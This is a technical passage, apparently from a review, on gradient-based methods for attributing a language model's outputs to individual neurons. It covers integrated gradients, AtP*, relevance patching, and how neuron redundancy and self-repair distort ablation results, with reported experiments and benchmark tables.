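One can also blend the baseline input with the actual input and let the model compute all hidden activations from the mixture, instead of setting the neurons' activations directly. For a language model, this means mixing the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens at the start of the network. At α = 0.5, each token's vector is halfway between its baseline and actual values. A neuron may stay inactive for most of the path, then activate suddenly.

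Dhamdhere and colleagues define a neuron's conductance as the part of the inputs' integrated gradients that flows through that neuron. They started from a sum over all inputs, which needed custom gradient operations and scaled poorly. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the chain rule removes this sum. If hₖ is the neuron's activation at step k, the conductance is approximately

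Σ m′(hₖ) × (hₖ − hₖ₋₁)

where m′(hₖ) is the gradient at step k. One multiplies each small change in the neuron's activation by the gradient at that point and adds up the results. The conductances of a layer again add up to the difference in m between the two inputs, provided that the layer carries all the information forward. The MLP neurons of a transformer layer do not, because the residual stream bypasses them, so their conductances account for only part of the difference.

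Conductance can give a neuron a large score even if it is inactive on both inputs. Suppose a neuron rises from 0 to 2 along the path while its gradient is 1, then falls back to 0 while its gradient is 3. Its conductance is 2 − 6 = −4, although patching its activation between the two inputs would not change the output.

A common hybrid averages the gradients over the blended inputs and multiplies the average by the total difference in the neuron's activation. This hybrid would give the neuron in the example a score of zero. Hanna and colleagues brought it to language models in 2024 to score the connections between components, and *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) uses their method because of saturation. The scores may not add up exactly, because the hidden activations do not change in equal steps.

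### Do averaged gradients predict ablation better?

Dhamdhere and colleagues tested conductance on an image classifier with 5,484 filters, the counterparts of neurons. For each of 100 images, they took the ten filters with the highest conductance, removed them one at a time, and compared each filter's conductance with the resulting drop in the predicted class's logit. They repeated this for three other scores, using the filters each score ranked highest. In a separate test, they used each score to select a few filters to distinguish five classes of images, then trained a simple classifier on those filters.

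| Score | Correlation with ablation | Accuracy with 5 filters | Accuracy with 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.07 | 46.5% | 60.5% |
| Average gradient along the path | 0.49 | 48.5% | 72.5% |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 68.9% | 87.8% |
| Activation × gradient | 0.92 | 56.9% | 84.4% |

The simple product best predicted the effects of ablation. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard this as an artefact of removing filters one at a time, which they say resembles computing a gradient. For neuron selection, however, the score should often estimate the effect of removing one unit, so the result favours the product. The comparison has a weakness, though, because each correlation covers only the filters that the score ranked highest. The four correlations therefore come from different sets of filters, and important filters that a score missed could not lower its correlation.

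Conductance was better at finding filters that characterise a class, particularly when selecting only five. It also found filters that mattered jointly. Removing an average of 3.7 of the top filters was enough to change the classifier's prediction.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested joint ablation on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They set the 10% of neurons furthest from their baseline activations back to those baselines, then compared the change in output with the sum of the neurons' scores. In the second layer, the average error was 255.5 for conductance with ten steps, 255.7 with 100 steps, and 255.3 for the plain product of gradient and activation difference. Neither averaging the gradient nor using more steps made any practical difference. They caution that this may not hold elsewhere, and generally advise against the plain product because of saturation. They had already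 removed one source of saturation by using outputs from before the softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities.

Both experiments used image networks, so they are weak evidence about transformers. But they suggest that averaging the gradient can leave accuracy unchanged or even reduce it, because the average measures something slightly different.

### Cost, baseline and path

Every step requires another forward and backward pass. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, ten steps take about as much compute as 30 forward passes, compared with three for a single gradient. The extra compute would be enough to patch 27 neurons directly, which may be a better use of it on a single prompt if the aim is to check the top of the list. Averaging still has an advantage for finding candidates, because patching the top neurons does not recover saturated ones.

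Interpolating the neurons' own activations may take even more computation. Overwriting all layers at once would prevent changes in early neurons from passing through later ones, so each layer may need its own path. Ten steps for each of 32 layers would take 320 backward passes, although each pass only has to go back as far as the layer being interpolated. Shrikumar and colleagues' conductance calculation avoids these separate paths by interpolating the input instead, but in their test, ten steps took 564 seconds, compared with 14 for the plain product. They attribute part of the gap to inefficient batching.

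A second objection is that the result depends on the baseline. For the tanh neuron at h = 3, the exact score is 3.98 with a baseline of 0, 0.12 with a baseline of 2, and 7.96 with a baseline of −3. But ablation depends on the baseline in the same way, so this is no reason to prefer a single gradient. If no baseline is clearly best, one can average the scores over several. The averaged scores then add up to the actual output minus the average output over those baselines, as *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) explains.

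Blending the input requires a baseline for the whole text. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend setting all embeddings to zero, though they admit this is not a valid input for a text network. They argue that it works because training gives unimportant words short vectors. This argument is weaker for Llama-type models, because the first layer rescales each vector before using it. Halving all the embeddings therefore barely affects that layer's computation, and its response changes mostly when α is close to zero. Using a contrasting prompt as the baseline avoids this problem.

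The most serious objection is that the path passes through states that the model never reaches on real text. A vector halfway between "Dallas" and "San Francisco" does not represent any token, and a layer in which every neuron is at half its activation may not correspond to any sentence. The gradients there can reflect how the network handles nonsense. One reply is that zero ablation also creates unusual states, often more extreme ones. Another is that completeness holds for any path, but completeness fixes only the total, not how the gradients divide it among the neurons.

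Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the scores add up to the difference in output, and using more steps if they do not. This check would catch the 15% error in the tanh example, but it would not show whether the total is divided correctly among the neurons. It can also miss numerical errors that cancel out across neurons.

Sundararajan et al. (2017) defend the straight path because it treats two inputs alike if they play the same role and have the same values. Later work found counterexamples to their claims that the method is unique. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four other sets of conditions, each of which uniquely identifies the method. The choice of a straight line is therefore not arbitrary, but these results don't show that the scores predict the effects of ablation.

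Other researchers have tried to steer the path away from flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined one connection in a circuit that GPT-2 uses to pick the right name in a sentence, and found that the gradient was close to zero on the first and last fifth of the straight path. Their method instead builds a path step by step, each time moving the activation in the direction that brings the model's output closest to its output at the baseline. Across six tasks, the circuits it selected reproduced the model's behaviour better than those selected by earlier gradient-based methods, by up to 17.7% on a single dataset.

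A contribution of zero is correct on flat stretches, because m does not change there. Flat stretches are a problem mainly when there are few steps, and Zhang and colleagues used five in this example. Their score also multiplies the average gradient along a curved path by the straight-line difference in activation, so it no longer has to add up to the total. A simpler remedy, at least for a neuron like the one in the tanh example, is to place more points where m changes quickly. In that example, 91% of the change happens between h = 0 and h = 1.5.

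### How often a straight line is good enough

Whether averaging is worth the extra computation depends on how strongly a real language model's output curves as a neuron's activation changes. Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024), in *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, measured this for individual MLP neurons in three BERT models and in Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used factual prompts that the model answered correctly with one token. They shifted each neuron's activation by amounts from −10 to +10 in steps of 0.2 and recorded the probability of the correct answer each time. This takes about 100 runs per neuron and prompt, so they could test only a sample.

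Zhao and colleagues call a neuron linear if, for shifts of up to 2 in either direction, the absolute correlation between the shift and the probability is at least 0.95. They tested the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each of 1,000 prompts (200 prompts for the 70B model). Between 91% and 98% of these neurons were linear, depending on the model. An appendix gives a lower figure of 88% for one of the BERT models.

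This is encouraging for the plain product, but saturated neurons, which matter most here, have small gradients and so are unlikely to be among the 100 largest. The high percentages suggest that a large gradient usually remains informative over a moderate distance, but they give little evidence of how often a neuron with a small gradient has a large effect. Randomly selected neurons had lower correlations, although rounding may partly explain this in Llama 2, where many gradients were close to the smallest differences that the 16-bit numbers could represent.

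A correlation of 0.95 also allows considerable curvature. For example, x² has a correlation of 0.97 with x between 0 and 1. At x = 0.5, its gradient is 1, so the linear estimate of the change when x moves to zero is 0.5, twice the actual 0.25. And a shift of 2 is often too small to reach a baseline of zero, since activations in Llama 2 7B ranged from about −22 to 7.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues fitted a straight line to the measured changes for 100 random neurons per prompt and compared its slope with the gradient from backpropagation. For the Llama models, the correlation was within 0.04 of zero, because the slopes and gradients agreed well in size but often differed in sign. Flipping the gradient's sign whenever the activation was positive raised the correlation to 0.98 for the 7B model, 0.96 for the 13B model and 0.78 for the 70B model.

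The sign problem is puzzling because a gradient is by definition the slope for very small shifts, so it must have the same sign as that slope. A mismatch that depends on the sign of the activation suggests a difference in conventions. For instance, this pattern would appear if the shifts changed the activation's absolute size and the gradient was that of a loss instead of a probability. The result is therefore not a good reason to flip signs in other software. A few patching runs on neurons with positive and negative activations would show whether the signs are right.

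Integrated gradients correlated less strongly with the measured slopes than the corrected gradient did, at 0.67 and 0.70 in the two smaller Llama models. But the test measured the slope around the current activation, while integrated gradients estimate the effect of moving all the way to the baseline. We would therefore expect a low correlation for saturated neurons, even if their scores are exact.

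The linear estimate also became less reliable when Zhao and colleagues raised many neurons at once. With 4,096 neurons and increases of up to 2, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes stayed above 0.8 in BERT-base but only above 0.5 in Llama 2 7B. All of these experiments used factual prompts with one-token answers and probability as the metric, which adds its own curvature. Finding out how often saturation hides important neurons would require repeating the measurements using logits, on neurons with large activations and small gradients.

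## Cancelling paths, noisy gradients and relevance patching

A gradient can also mislead because a neuron affects the output along many paths. What the neuron adds to the residual stream can change the output of every later layer. If a path can either pass through or bypass each of these layers, a neuron with ten layers above it has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, paths to the output. The gradient sums the slopes along all of them, and a small error on one path can distort the total. Researchers have tried to fix this by running extra computations where the gradient fails and by changing the rules of the backward pass.

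### Paths that cancel

Suppose a neuron directly raises m by 3.0 by adding to the residual stream a vector that favours the right token. A later layer responds to this vector by lowering m, and the gradient estimates this contribution as −2.9, so the neuron's score is 0.1. If the later layer's real contribution is −2.61, the neuron's true effect is 0.39. The gradient is exact on the direct path and off by about 10% on the other, yet the score is only about a quarter of the true effect. If both contributions had the same sign, the same error would hardly matter, since the score would be 5.9 and the true effect 5.61.

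Kramár and colleagues found neurons that fit this pattern in Pythia-12B. Their prompt asks for Barcelona's country, and the contrasting prompt asks for Beijing's. For three neurons whose effects attribution patching had badly underestimated, the ratios of direct effect to total effect were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77, and the ratio in the example above is about 7.7. The third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation explains its low score, the paths that cancel must all run through later layers.

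Two paths that nearly cancel on one prompt often do not cancel on the next, so averaging absolute scores over many prompts reduces the problem, as Kramár and colleagues found.

### Saturated attention

An attention head computes an attention score for each position available to it by taking the dot product of the current position's query vector and that position's key vector. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which add up to 1 and determine how much the head takes from each position.

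The attention softmax is nearly flat when one position has almost all the weight. Suppose a head attends over two positions, and the score of the first is 7 higher. The first position then has a weight of 0.999, and the slope of this weight with respect to the score is about 0.0009. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the weight drops to 0.047, a change of 0.95. The gradient predicts a change of 0.009, about 100 times too small. This error affects the estimate for an MLP neuron if the neuron matters by influencing where a later head attends.

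Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, describe a different way in which attention gradients vanish. If a_j is the attention score of position j, s_j its weight, and g_j the gradient of m with respect to that weight, then

∂m/∂a_j = s_j × Σ_k s_k × (g_j − g_k)

When two positions have attention weights of 0.5 each and contain the same information, g_j equals g_k and the gradient is zero. Lowering one attention score moves weight to the other position, so the head's output stays the same. The gradient correctly predicts the result of changing one score, but changing both would have a large effect. This is an example of the compensation discussed in the next section.

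### Normalisation and noise

A Llama-type model divides the residual vector by its root mean square before each attention layer, before each MLP, and before computing the logits. This operation, RMSNorm, makes all contributions to the vector depend on one another, because a larger contribution from one neuron shrinks the rest.

In a two-dimensional example, one contribution adds 3 to a vector's first coordinate and another adds 4 to its second, so the vector's length is 5. Let m be the first coordinate divided by this length, which differs from RMSNorm only by a constant factor. Then m is 0.6, and the second contribution affects it only through the length.

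| | Contribution of 3 | Contribution of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient × contribution | 0.384 | −0.384 | 0 |
| The same, with the length held fixed | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Effect of setting only this contribution to zero | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The ordinary scores always add up to zero, because scaling the whole vector leaves its normalised version unchanged. Holding the length fixed makes the scores add up to m and gives the exact effect of the first contribution, but it misses the effect of the second entirely. The ordinary gradient is nearly right for the second. Nanda recommends holding the denominator fixed for large components. Kramár and colleagues expect this to help mainly when patching the whole residual stream.

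Gradients also tend to become noisy in deep networks, meaning they can differ a lot between two nearly identical inputs. Each layer on a path multiplies the gradient by its local slope. If 20 layers each contribute an independent 10% error, the product is typically off by about 45%. *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes this noise as a main reason why attribution patching becomes unreliable in large models.

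### AtP*: recomputing attention and dropping layers

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues developed AtP*, a version of attribution patching designed to miss fewer important components. It handles saturated attention and cancellation separately.

For queries and keys, AtP* recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the queries, keys and attention weights.
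2. Combine the queries from the contrasting prompt with the keys from the original prompt, and compute the attention weights that result. Do the same with the roles of queries and keys reversed, changing one key at a time.
3. Multiply the change in each attention weight by the gradient of m with respect to that weight.

In the saturated-head example, step 2 gives the true change of 0.95, so only the rest of the network is approximated linearly. The extra computation for all queries and keys takes less than two forward passes. However, this correction applies only to the scores of the queries and keys themselves. When an MLP neuron influences a later head's queries, its gradient still passes through the flat softmax.

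Against cancellation, AtP* uses a procedure called GradDrop. It runs one backward pass for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. A neuron's final score is

1/(L − 1) × Σ_ℓ |(h′ − h) × ∂m_ℓ/∂h|

where h′ is the neuron's activation on the contrasting prompt and ∂m_ℓ/∂h is the gradient with layer ℓ blocked. Suppose the neuron with contributions of 3.0 and −2.9 is in a 12-layer model, and the second contribution passes through a single later layer. Blocking that layer gives 3.0, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The new score is (3.0 + 10 × 0.1)/11, or 0.36. It is a coincidence that this is so close to the true 0.39, since the same neuron would score 0.19 in a 32-layer model. But either value lifts the neuron well above its original 0.1, which makes it more likely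 that someone will patch it.

This takes L backward passes per prompt pair. Reusing intermediate results reduces that to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2, which is still 16.5 for Llama 3 8B.

Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to compute the scores and then patch neurons in ranked order until they found the ones with the largest real effects. Plain attribution patching already outperformed all the alternatives they tried, such as patching neurons in random order or in blocks. On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop moved the most underrated neurons much further up the ranking. Recomputing the softmax made a large difference for queries and keys. AtP* still missed a small minority of the important neurons.

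The gain from GradDrop was smaller on a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an", where averaging over them had already reduced cancellation. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP* for a single pair of prompts, but plain attribution patching for neurons on a larger set. Anyone who scores neurons over hundreds of prompts can probably skip GradDrop's extra backward passes.

### Checking for neurons the ranking missed

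Even a good ranking gives no guarantee about the neurons that nobody patches. Kramár and colleagues propose a statistical check:

1. Set aside the neurons at the top of the ranking, for example the first 1,024.
2. Pick a random subset of the remaining neurons, patch all of them at once, and record the change in m. Repeat this many times.
3. For each neuron, subtract the average change in runs without it from the average change in runs with it.
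4. Use a t-test to find an effect size that, at a chosen level of confidence, no remaining neuron exceeds.

Each run provides information about every neuron, so the check takes far fewer runs than patching neurons individually. It assumes that the neurons' effects roughly add up. If each subset contains a share p of the neurons, pairwise interactions bias the estimate for a neuron by p times the sum of that neuron's interactions. Smaller subsets reduce this bias, but each neuron then appears in fewer runs, so the check needs more runs. The bound applies to each neuron separately, so many neurons with effects below it could still matter together.

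### Freezing parts of the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, needs only one backward pass. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method that passes a network's output back through the layers and divides it among the units at each step. Jafari and colleagues combined this method with attribution patching. Arora and colleagues developed the same idea concurrently and applied it to individual MLP neurons.

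The forward pass stays exactly as it is. In the backward pass, RelP treats certain quantities as constants, as if they did not depend on the input. Arora and colleagues use four rules for Llama-type models:

- **RMSNorm:** freeze the root mean square by which the model divides the residual vector.
- **SiLU** (another name for Swish): write the function as z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and freeze σ(z).
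- **Attention:** freeze the attention weights, so that the gradient flows only through the information that a head copies, and not through its choice of positions.
- **Products:** where the MLP multiplies its gate by the linear factor w_in · x, halve the gradient.

The SiLU rule shows why this can improve on a plain gradient. If the gate of a later neuron has an input of z = −2, SiLU outputs −0.24 and its slope is −0.09. Multiplying the input by the slope gives an estimated change of 0.18 from an input of zero, which has the wrong sign. The rule instead multiplies the input by the frozen factor σ(−2), which is 0.12, and gets the exact value of −0.24.

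This works because the frozen factor is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the current point, which equals the average slope between them. For this operation alone, with a zero baseline, RelP gives the same result as integrated gradients without any intermediate steps. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives a version of the rule for any smooth activation function that is zero at zero.

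The argument is weaker when the baseline is another prompt. If z is 2 on one prompt and 1 on the other, the average slope between them is 1.03. The ordinary gradient at z = 2 is 1.09, which is closer to that average than the 0.88 RelP uses. Any advantage of RelP with contrasting prompts has to come from the network as a whole, and only experiments can establish it.

### Why total relevance is conserved

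Edin and colleagues illustrate the need for halving with a product of two factors that depend on the same input. Let x be 3 and the factors be 4x and 5x, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 12 × 5 = 120, and multiplying it by x gives a score of 360. Setting x to zero would lower the product by only 180. The score is twice as large because the gradient counts the effect once through each factor, so halving the score corrects it.

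More generally, if multiplying the input x by α multiplies a function f by αᵏ, Euler's theorem gives

x · ∂f/∂x = k × f(x)

With the frozen quantities held constant, RMSNorm and attention are linear, so k is 1 and the scores of their inputs add up to the output. The gated MLP has k = 2 because it multiplies two linear functions of x. Without the halving rule, its inputs would get twice the right total, and a path through ten gated MLPs would count 1,024 times.

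With all four rules in place, each layer passes on the total it receives. If m is a difference between two logits, the scores of all coordinates of the residual stream, summed over all positions, equal m at every depth. The neurons of a single MLP account for only part of this total, since the rest bypasses them. In models with bias terms, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, the biases also account for part of it. As with integrated gradients, a correct total does not guarantee that each neuron's score is correct.

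### Agreement with activation patching

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of prompts like Nanda's sentence about John and Mary. Their metric was the difference between the two names' logits. They used ordinary gradients and RelP to estimate the effects of patching, then correlated each method's estimates with the measured effects.

| Model | MLP outputs, ordinary gradient | MLP outputs, RelP | Residual stream, ordinary gradient | Residual stream, RelP |
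|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |

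RelP came closer to the measured effects in every row. The gain was smaller for most models' attention outputs, and in GPT-2 Small the ordinary gradient was slightly better there (0.979 versus 0.962).

The largest improvement, from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large, is not typical. In Gemma2-2B, a larger model, the ordinary gradient already reached 0.910 for MLP outputs, so model size alone does not explain when the gradient fails. A few components with large errors can also lower a correlation. In GPT-2 Small, for example, the ordinary gradient is especially inaccurate for the first MLP.

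The Qwen2-7B row is the most relevant to selecting neurons in current models and also the least encouraging. A correlation of 0.622 means RelP accounts for about 39% of the variation in the measured effects. The experiment also summed the scores over all coordinates of an MLP's output, so it tested how well RelP estimates the effect of a whole MLP, not whether it ranks the neurons inside correctly. Jafari and colleagues did not freeze the attention weights, so their results support a milder set of changes than Arora and colleagues use.

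In a second experiment, Jafari and colleagues selected SAE latents and neurons in Pythia-70M for subject-verb agreement. Latents selected with RelP reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those selected by integrated gradients with ten steps, and neurons selected with RelP reproduced it better.

### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

Arora and colleagues provide more direct evidence about neurons. Their agreement benchmark has four kinds of sentences, from "The parents" to "The athlete that the managers like", and 40 held-out test pairs of each kind. The metric is again the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

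They judge a selected set of neurons by two measures. Faithfulness asks how much of the behaviour survives when only the selected neurons work normally and the others are at their averages:

faithfulness = (m with only the set intact − m with no neurons intact) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons intact)

A perfect set has a faithfulness of 1. Completeness applies the same formula to the neurons outside the set. Its ideal value is 0, which means that none of the behaviour remains without the selected neurons. If m is 4 in the full model, 0.5 with every neuron set to its average and 3.65 with only the selected neurons intact, faithfulness is 0.9.

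RelP needed about 200 neurons to reach nearly perfect values on both measures. Integrated gradients needed more, although it used ten backward passes and RelP only one. RelP also did better when the baseline was zero instead of a contrasting sentence. In the pruning audit, by contrast, integrated gradients had been better than RelP at finding rows that a model could do without.

The number of distinct neurons may be lower than 200, because Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position. They do not ablate the attention heads in this comparison, so the heads still work normally and may contribute a good deal. The held-out sentences follow the same templates as the training sentences.

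*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* provides some evidence beyond a single template. It uses RelP to propose neurons in Pythia-1b, then tests them by intervening on the model. It finds that 18 neurons and one attention head carry most of the signal for agreement. It identifies the head by intervening on heads directly, which is practical because the model has only 128 of them. The paper also reports that this circuit, which came from sentences like "The key to the cabinet", works for other sentence types and for real sentences from Wikipedia.

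Arora and colleagues also tried RelP on questions with two reasoning steps, such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Because the scores add up to the metric, they could set the cut-off as a share of the total and keep every neuron that contributed at least 0.5%. This gave 257 neurons for the Dallas question, after they had manually excluded 12 neurons from all their circuits. They chose 23 of the 257 that had meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 such questions, changing a single neuron from the "say a capital" group could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. These neurons affect the answer, but Arora and colleagues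 chose them partly by their descriptions, so the result doesn't test the ranking alone.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Comparisons by a method's own developers are easier to trust when they use a shared test. *MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, provides such a test for methods that look for circuits, with public leaderboards and a private test set. Arora and colleagues ran RelP on MIB's tasks for Llama 3.1. The scores below measure how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. The names task uses sentences like the one about John and Mary, and the ARC tasks use science questions.

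| Method | Names | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients, blended inputs | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients, blended activations | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
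| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

RelP's average on the benchmark only equals that of plain attribution patching, which did better on two of the five tasks, although Arora and colleagues call RelP the best-performing method. They report the best of several RelP variants, which slightly favours their method. These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole MLPs, so the results are weak evidence about single neurons, but they suggest that RelP's large advantage in the correlation tests need not lead to better selections.

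Later work on the benchmark has not settled on one method. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that particularly effective approaches included combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

Edin and colleagues claim the best results so far on the benchmark's circuit track. Their method also freezes the normalisation and halves products, and they found that these two changes help considerably more together than either does alone. Instead of freezing the attention weights, they recompute the softmax in the backward pass at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights more evenly and keeps the gradient from vanishing. They compare their method with those in the benchmark's original evaluation, which did not include RelP, so it is unclear which of the two is better, especially for neurons.

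### Gradients of a substitute model

One can object that RelP's scores do not describe the model under study. The modified gradient belongs to a substitute model that gives the same output on the current prompt but would respond differently to changes. In the normalisation example, the contribution of 4 gets a score of zero, although removing it would raise m by 0.4. A neuron that matters only because it affects where a later head attends also gets a score of zero if the attention weights are frozen. Edin and colleagues similarly argue that freezing attention weights can discard crucial information.

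Arora and colleagues reply that they use the substitute model only to choose neurons, and evaluate the resulting circuit on the original model. This is a good answer for the selected set, because if 200 neurons reproduce the behaviour in the original model, it does not matter much how they were found. Near-perfect completeness also limits how much the neurons outside the set can contribute on the tested sentences.

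The reply does not justify reading an individual RelP score as the effect of ablating that neuron, and it does not help when researchers skip the evaluation. As a precaution, researchers can also compute the ordinary gradient, which takes only one more backward pass, and patch the neurons that rank high on either list. This gives neurons that act through attention weights or normalisation a chance of being tested, unless the ordinary gradient misses them too.

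## Testing a selected set when neurons are redundant

A gradient score estimates the effect of changing one neuron while the rest of the model runs normally. Adding up the scores of a set of neurons can misestimate their combined effect, because several neurons may have the same function, later layers may compensate when neurons are removed, and the estimate becomes less accurate as more activations change at once.

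### Why single scores do not add up

Suppose m is the larger of two neurons' activations, and both are 1. Setting either neuron to zero leaves m at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Ablating them one at a time therefore makes both look unimportant, and a more accurate score would not help, because the true effect of each ablation is zero. Interpretability researchers call this an OR gate, since either neuron is enough to keep m at 1. Restoring activations does reveal the OR gate, because if both neurons start at zero, setting either one back to 1 brings m back to 1.

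The opposite happens if m is the smaller of the two activations, because the separate effects then add up to twice the joint effect.

A second-order Taylor expansion shows how the problem grows with the size of the set. Zeroing neurons with activations h_i lowers m by approximately

Σ_i h_i × ∂m/∂h_i − ½ Σ_i Σ_j h_i × h_j × ∂²m/∂h_i∂h_j

The first sum is the total of the gradient-times-activation scores, which leave out the second sum. Five neurons have 10 pairs that can interact, and 100 neurons have 4,950. Interactions can cancel, but among redundant neurons they tend to have the same sign. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that the linear estimate became less reliable when they changed thousands of neurons together. In the Gemma-2-2B project on the Dallas prompt, the estimate of the patch's effect was also too high by about a third.

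### Six neurons that promote vowels after "an"

Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". They are in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", with a probability of 75%. Setting the six neurons to zero changes the top prediction to "crucial", with a probability of 33%.

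They tested the group on 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", whether or not the group had passed their earlier tests on those prompts. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the normal prediction and the change in the probability of the normal top token, which averages 0.57.

| Intervention | Median divergence | Average change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
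| Remove the MLP neurons in the six layers | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six in those layers | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The last two interventions spare four neurons that are important on many kinds of prompts. Removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Removing the six selected neurons did more damage than removing almost all 86,016 neurons in their layers, so some of the others presumably push towards wrong words when the six are missing. The six hardly mattered on some prompts, such as "to give you an", where the model can predict "example" from the phrase itself.

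Shilov and colleagues tested what each of the six neurons contributes, using 100 prompts on which the group had passed. They removed all the other MLP neurons in the group's layers except the same four, then tried all 64 subsets of the six. L14:11888 below means neuron 11888 in layer 14.

| Members kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.65 |
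| All except L14:11888, L5:3846 and L12:14182 | 2.20 |
| Only L14:11888 and L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| Only L5:3846 and L12:14182 | About 0.2 |
| Only L14:11888 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

L14:11888 can do most of the work alone, yet the model barely changes without it. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting".

The choice of measure exaggerates the contrast a little. The divergence is lowest at the normal prediction and grows roughly with the square of small changes in the logits, so six equal and independent contributions would together cause about 36 times the divergence of one. But removing one member adds only about 0.01, and 36 times that is about 0.36, far below 4.56, so redundancy probably explains most of the gap.

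A ranking by exact single-neuron effects could put all six near the bottom. The discovery pipeline probably found them because it selects the top five neurons in each layer, and the six are all in different layers. A single ranking over the whole model might have missed them.

Other groups are much less redundant. One group of seven neurons in layers 23 to 27 helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as "Delta" from "Delta.exe". Removing L23:6134 alone raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Redundant and less redundant groups have similar-looking member lists, so telling them apart requires removing neurons individually and in combinations.

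Counting changed answers can also make neurons or heads look more redundant than they are. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines attention heads in models that take images as well as text. In Qwen-VL 7B, ablating 21 heads together changed some answers, and 85.5% of those did not change when any one head was ablated alone. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. However, ablating single heads still shifted the margin between answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Many small contributions that add up would look the same as redundancy if only changed answers were counted, so the margin is worth measuring as well.

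### Compensation by later layers

Early evidence of redundancy came from attention heads. A review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), cites work from 2019 in which BERT lost little performance after 70 to 90% of its heads were removed. It also describes an experiment on a translation model in which researchers repeatedly removed the heads with the smallest effects and re-evaluated the rest after each removal, in case some had started to compensate for the missing ones.

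*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model can cause another layer to compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to individual attention heads and ordinary text. It found that compensation is imperfect and noisy, and traced part of it to a small number of MLP neurons that normally erase what earlier components have written.

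More recently, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of a loss the rest of the model restores. They used sentences like Nanda's about John and Mary, with the same logit difference as the metric, and removed attention heads that retrieve the right name. Their accounting is

H = D − R − B − N

where D is the direct contribution of the removed heads and H is the actual fall in the metric. R is the relief from "copy-suppression" heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and N is the effect of normalisation. With ten heads removed from GPT-2 XL, the model made up for 0.97 logits of the loss, of which R accounted for 0.32 and B for 0.51.

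Compensation was weaker in larger models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at a direct loss of 0.5 logits. The 410M model compensated for the whole loss and ended slightly above its normal value, while 0.38 logits of the loss remained in the 12B model. This is partly because copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smaller model and only 0.2 in the larger one, so there is less suppression to remove. If neurons behave like these heads, ablation understates importance most in small models, which researchers often use to test gradient scores.

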